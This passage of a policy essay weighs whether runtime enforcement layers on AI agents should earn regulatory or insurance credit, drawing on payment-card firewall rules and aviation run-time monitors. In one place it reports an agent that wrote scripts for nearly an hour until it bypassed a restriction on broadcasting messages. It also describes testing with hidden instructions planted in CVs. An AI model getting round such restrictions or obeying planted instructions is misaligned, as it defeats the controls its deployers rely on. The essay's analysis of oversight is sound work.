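Rules for payment cards provide a better test of whether credit weakens other safeguards. Businesses that handle card payments must follow PCI DSS, a security standard set by a council of the card companies. From 30 June 2008, it required them to protect their public web applications by either having specialists review the code for weaknesses or installing a web application firewall, which inspects traffic to a website and blocks attacks that match its rules. A business that installed the firewall could skip the code review.

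Ristic (2008), himself a firewall specialist, predicted in *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?* that companies would buy firewalls as "the less ugly choice" because reviewing code was slow and expensive. He worried that some would install the product without actively using it.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) tried to limit the damage by recommending both a review and a firewall where possible, though it accepted that this could be too costly or complicated. It also warned that installing a firewall neither removed the need to develop software securely nor guaranteed compliance. However, it let companies meet the review option by using automated scanning tools properly, so the alternative to a firewall no longer had to be a full code review.

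WhiteHat Security's *Website Security Statistics Report* (2013) has the best figures on what happened to the code. WhiteHat compared survey answers from 76 organisations with the vulnerabilities it had found in their websites. The 55 per cent with a firewall had 11 per cent more vulnerabilities than the others, took 8 per cent longer to fix them and fixed a 7 per cent smaller share of them. In most industries, only about a third of organisations had set a firewall to block attacks.

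There are good reasons to doubt that this shows firewalls made companies careless about their code. WhiteHat suggests that companies may have bought firewalls because their records were poor. Companies that used automatic tools to analyse their code also did worse, with 15 per cent more vulnerabilities and 26 per cent slower repairs, and it's hard to believe that analysing code makes it less secure. Industry differences may explain part of the gap. Banks were the least likely to have a firewall and averaged 11 serious vulnerabilities per website, against 56 across all industries. WhiteHat also sold vulnerability testing, which competes with firewalls for the same budgets. A better study would follow the same companies before and after they bought a firewall, but nobody seems to have published one.

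Organisations in the survey named compliance as both their main reason for fixing vulnerabilities and the main reason why vulnerabilities went unfixed. WhiteHat Security explains that after companies pay for what a standard requires, they often have no money left for anything more effective. In Securosis' *The Good (Yes, Good) And Bad Of PCI*, security staff said they were finally getting resources they had lacked, although many complained that these covered only the minimum. Credit for enforcement layers could similarly bring in new money while diverting some of the existing budget from work such as testing the agent.

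The card council has since replaced the choice with a duty to use automated protection against web attacks, which applies after 31 March 2025, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How should PCI DSS v4.x requirements noted as superseded by another requirement*. SC Media points out that companies can comply with a firewall or with other tools. The duty to develop software securely also applies, according to CRS (2025), a project that supplies rules for firewalls. The council thus made automated protection a minimum requirement instead of a substitute. This removed the option that Ristic had worried about, but it doesn't prove that the old choice had failed, because attacks and technology had also changed in 17 years.

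### What an aircraft maker must offer in return

Aviation engineers have developed a more demanding form of substitution. Aircraft makers normally use design-time assurance, showing through design and testing that software is safe before it flies. This is difficult for a complex function, such as a neural network that steers a delivery drone. *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), a practice from the standards organisation ASTM International, describes run-time assurance as an alternative or an addition. A safety monitor watches the complex function or its effect on the aircraft. If the function goes wrong or takes the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disconnects it and starts a recovery function, such as a simple program that makes the drone hover.

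Under this approach, the maker has to prove less about the neural network but more about everything around it, and must determine the safe boundaries and how well the monitor covers them. AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* also requires the run-time system's components to meet the level of design assurance set by a safety assessment. A monitor that prevents a crash into a crowd therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that prevents a late delivery.

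The boundaries also need a margin. Suppose the drone flies at 15 metres a second, the monitor checks its position once a second, and the recovery function needs 45 metres to stop it. The monitor must then intervene at least 60 metres before the drone reaches a forbidden area. Knight's position limits lacked such a margin because they ignored orders sent but not yet completed. The retailer would make the same mistake if its daily cap of 4,000 euros counted only refunds already paid, because refunds approved but not yet paid could take the total above the cap.

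The refund agent suits this design fairly well. Its boundary is an amount of money, its monitor can be a short rule, and its recovery function is to stop and pass the customer to a clerk. Ranking job applicants doesn't suit it, because nobody can write the difference between a fair and an unfair ranking as a short rule.

Aviation offers more evidence about what engineers consider a fair exchange than about results. ASTM International (2021) expects the practice to help aircraft makers gain acceptance for functions that were hard to certify, but this expectation isn't evidence of actual approvals. ASTM International says the 2017 version gave guidance on showing a civil aviation authority that a drone's behaviour stays within bounds. The authority still makes its own decision when a maker follows the practice.

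### More powerful agents and less careful providers

Critics could accept all this and still object that credit would have harmful side effects. People who feel protected sometimes take more risks, a pattern known as risk compensation. Suppose the retailer limits its agent to refunds of 50 euros and loses 3,000 euros a year to 100 harmful refunds averaging 30 euros each. A layer that lets 24 of them through would reduce the loss to 720 euros. But if the retailer then feels safe enough to raise the limit to 500 euros, and the 24 harmful refunds that get through now average 190 euros, it loses 4,560 euros a year, about 50% more than before it bought the layer.

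Nobody seems to have measured whether deployers do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who oversee AI systems tend to trust them too much, but that finding concerns reviewers, not the managers who decide what an agent may do.

Giving an agent more power can also bring benefits. Honest customers get their money sooner, and the clerk has more time for difficult cases. The retailer may reasonably accept higher losses in return, if the losses are its own. If others would bear them, a regulator can tie the credit to a list of the agent's permissions and limits, so that raising the limit to 500 euros suspends the credit until someone reassesses the system. This wouldn't help if the retailer left the limits alone but stopped watching the agent.

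Credit might also make providers less careful. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that safety assessments often depend on whether a control blocked the harm, and rarely count attempted violations. If a provider releases a worse agent that attempts 300 harmful refunds instead of 100, a layer that misses 24 per cent of them lets through 72 instead of 24. The worse agent also gets more chances to get around the layer. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages.

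A regulator could respond by counting the harmful actions an agent proposes, whether or not the layer stops them, and withdrawing credit if the number rises. Layers can log blocked actions, so the data would be cheap to collect, and retailers could use the logs to compare providers. But injured people could also use the logs in court, which gives companies a reason not to look for harmful proposals. The regulator would therefore have to penalise concealment more heavily than a high count.

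### Cheap certificates and shared failures

Small companies may buy a certificate without getting much protection. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a test shop with 35 known flaws and paid six scanning services, priced at 250 to 2,995 dollars a year, to check it. All six certified versions of the shop that still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real online shops and found that 86 per cent had faults that should have disqualified them. Most small merchants rely on such scans and on questionnaires they fill in themselves, because the card rules require on-site audits only for larger merchants.

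Size is only part of the explanation, since the large American retailer Target leaked details of 40 million cards in 2013 despite having been marked as compliant. But a small retailer has less money for its own tests, so it would often be better off with a cap that its payment provider enforces than with a certified layer it can't configure. Regulators could also copy the researchers' method by sending certifiers a refund agent with planted faults, such as a second payment key, and suspending any certifier that misses the faults.

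It is harder to remove the danger that one vendor's faulty update will disable the checks at many companies. A list of approved layers would increase that danger, because companies would tend to buy from the list. Vendors can release updates to a few customers first, but someone has to check each stage, since Knight also installed its code in stages and still missed a server. If the checks failed anyway, a cap in the payment provider's own software would still limit the loss. Companies without layers are also exposed to shared failures because they share models, so this risk is a weak reason to avoid layers, though it does justify limiting the credit for any one product.

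### Four designs for two agents

Regulators could give runtime enforcement layers no credit, require them as a minimum, offer limited credit for measured results, or accept them in place of other safeguards.

| Design | Refund agent | Recruitment agent | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | The retailer buys a layer if it saves more than it costs | The employer may underspend, because applicants bear the harm | A way to detect and punish harm |
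| Required minimum, no further reward | A daily cap that the agent can't change | No unreviewed rejections, and no access to unrelated applicants' files | Clear definitions, and inspectors who look for ways around the control |
| Capped credit based on field evidence | A limited premium discount for one type of loss | Fewer routine inspections, but the same approvals | Field data, skilled assessors and the power to withdraw credit |
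| Full substitution | The layer replaces the clerk | The layer replaces the recruiter's approval | Proof that the layer protects people at least as well |

**No credit** is the simplest design to administer. WhiteHat took a similar position in 2013 when it called for "more secure software, NOT more security software". Giving no credit works reasonably well for the retailer, which can compare the price of a layer with its own losses. For recruitment, it depends on regulators discovering the harm afterwards.

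Regulators could set **a required minimum**, as the SEC and the card council both ended up doing. Nannini and colleagues read the AI Act as already requiring limits outside the model for high-risk agents. On that reading, the requirement would apply to the recruitment agent from December 2027. A regulator can require a recruiter to approve every rejection without estimating a miss rate. It does need to define a rejection, so that an employer can't avoid the rule by leaving applicants without an answer, and to test whether the agent can send one without approval. The main weakness is that companies have no reason to do better than the minimum. A legal requirement beyond a simple cap would be hard to justify for the retailer, which already pays for most of its mistakes.

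**Capped credit.** The company would first have to show how well its layer works in its own deployment. Suppose an assessor plants 60 independent harmful refunds in the retailer's live system, with safeguards that stop any real payment, and the layer misses three. That miss rate of 5 per cent implies a twentyfold reduction, but with so few tests the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent, so the insurer credits only an eightfold reduction. Better results could raise the credit to at most tenfold, the ceiling that process engineers apply to ordinary control systems. The credit would cover only the type of refund tested, and would end after a year or when the agent received new permissions.

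For the recruitment agent, an assessor could submit test CVs containing hidden instructions and check whether other applicants' files leaked. A good result might earn the employer fewer inspections of its data controls, but no credit for the fairness of its rankings. No source seems to propose this exact design, although Zhu and Xu and colleagues make similar proposals to price insurance by an agent's permissions and activity records. This design is the hardest for small companies, which can't easily pay for field tests. Insurers are better placed than regulators to try it first because their own money is at risk.

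The original card rule allowed a simple version of **full substitution**, and the ASTM practice allows a much stricter one. No regulator seems to offer it for AI agents in general. Suppose the retailer's clerk reviews 1,000 large refunds a year, of which 30 are fraudulent, averaging 480 euros each. The layer stops 12 of the 30, and the clerk catches 10 of the other 18. Without the clerk, the retailer would save perhaps 2,500 euros in wages and lose another 4,800 to fraud. If the clerk caught only four, the extra loss would be 1,920 euros and replacing her would make sense. The decision depends on how many fraudulent refunds the clerk catches that the layer misses, which is still unknown for real clerks.

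For the recruitment agent, the employer would save the recruiter's time but applicants would suffer from the extra mistakes, so a similar calculation by the employer would be misleading. A regulator would need evidence of the applicants' losses, including jobs they might have got. The AI Act's human oversight requirement leaves little room for the exchange anyway.

Some designs are also easier to reverse than others. An insurer can end a discount at the next renewal, and a regulator that starts with no credit can add some as field data arrive. Substitution is harder to undo, because companies dismiss the people and cancel the reviews that the control replaced. The card industry let companies choose between a firewall and a code review for almost 17 years.
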